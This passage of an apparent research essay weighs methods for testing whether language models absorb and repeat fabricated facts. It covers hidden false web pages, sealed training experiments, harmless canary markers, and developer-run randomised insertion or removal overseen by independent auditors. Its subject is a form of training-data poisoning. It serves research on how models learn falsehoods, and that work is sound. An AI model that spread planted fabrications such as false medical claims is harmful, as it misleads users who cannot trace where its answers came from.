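Unlike random strings, invented facts can mislead people. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding them in web pages so that ordinary visitors never see them. They argue that any loss of data quality would affect only scrapers who collect the page without permission. But they overlook people who later use the model and can't tell where its answers came from. A false claim about recovery from knee surgery is more likely to hurt those people than one about a pie.

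Warnings on the page are not enough of a safeguard. The bixonimania preprints said they were made up, and a medical journal still published a paper that cited one of them. Researchers can take down their own pages at the end of a study, but they can't remove copies on other sites or undo what a model has already learned.

A sealed test environment avoids most of these risks. Researchers keep the false documents on their own computers, train a model that the public cannot use, and destroy or secure both afterwards. They also have to be careful when sharing materials for others to check. Wei and colleagues put their inserted texts online, including biographies of invented people, where another company could collect them for training. Researchers could instead share false medical claims in an encrypted archive.

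The main objection to sealed tests is that they leave out much of what determines whether a real fabrication spreads. Developers filter the web before training, search engines decide which pages people find, and readers choose what to copy. Researchers can run their documents through public filters, as Graf and colleagues did, but they can't reproduce a company's private ones. A sealed collection of pages also can't realistically show how a search engine would rank a false page among millions of others.

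Combining a sealed experiment with harmless markers on the public web would partly answer this objection. Suppose a developer confirms that 5% of marked pages entered its training text, and a sealed experiment finds that one page about a fabrication raises the repeat rate by 2 percentage points. Publishing one such page would then raise the rate by an average of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points. This estimate assumes that pages with fabrications pass through filters as easily as the marked pages, and that the sealed model learns as readily as the commercial one.

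Researchers could also follow fabrications that are already public, such as the invented references that Retraction Watch reports. This adds no new falsehoods, but researchers should report any fabrication they find to the journal, and a correction would change what later models read. Delaying the report to protect the study would leave readers with the false reference for longer.

### What only developers can test

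Only a developer can randomise facts in the training run of a model that the public will use. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends inserting canaries in that run, because the audit then measures the released model without requiring another to be trained. Inserting fabrications this way would expose users to them. A developer could use harmless invented facts in the released model and test false medical claims in an otherwise identical private model, though training a second full-size model would be expensive.

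Developers could also randomise removal, which adds no falsehoods. They could list fabrications from an older assistant's conversations, look for them in the text collected for the next model, and delete a random half. Zhang and colleagues use similar random selection to define what it means for a model not to have been trained on a text. The remaining ethical problem is that developers would knowingly leave the other half in place, so this design should exclude claims that could cause serious harm.

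Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments changed 1.8% of a model's training text, and the model answered 55.15% of 10,000 held-out benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original. This is limited reassurance for a company that might worry about damaging an expensive model, because their largest model had only 2.7 billion weights and such a company trains much larger ones. They note that even open training runs rarely include experiments.

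Outsiders could check the result only if the developer released the list of fabrications, the random assignment, and the number of copies of each fabrication that remained after filtering. *Unmasking the Secret Code* recommends that auditors also report the training settings, when the copies appeared and how far apart, and how long after the last copy the model was tested. The developer should also describe the chat training that followed and publish every answer the model gave, including those about the held-out fabrications. It could do all this without publishing the rest of its training text.

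An independent organisation could make the result more credible by choosing the fabrications itself and randomly selecting half for the developer to insert into the training text. It would keep the other half secret until it had tested the finished model, so the developer could neither add those fabrications to the training text nor train the model to avoid them.
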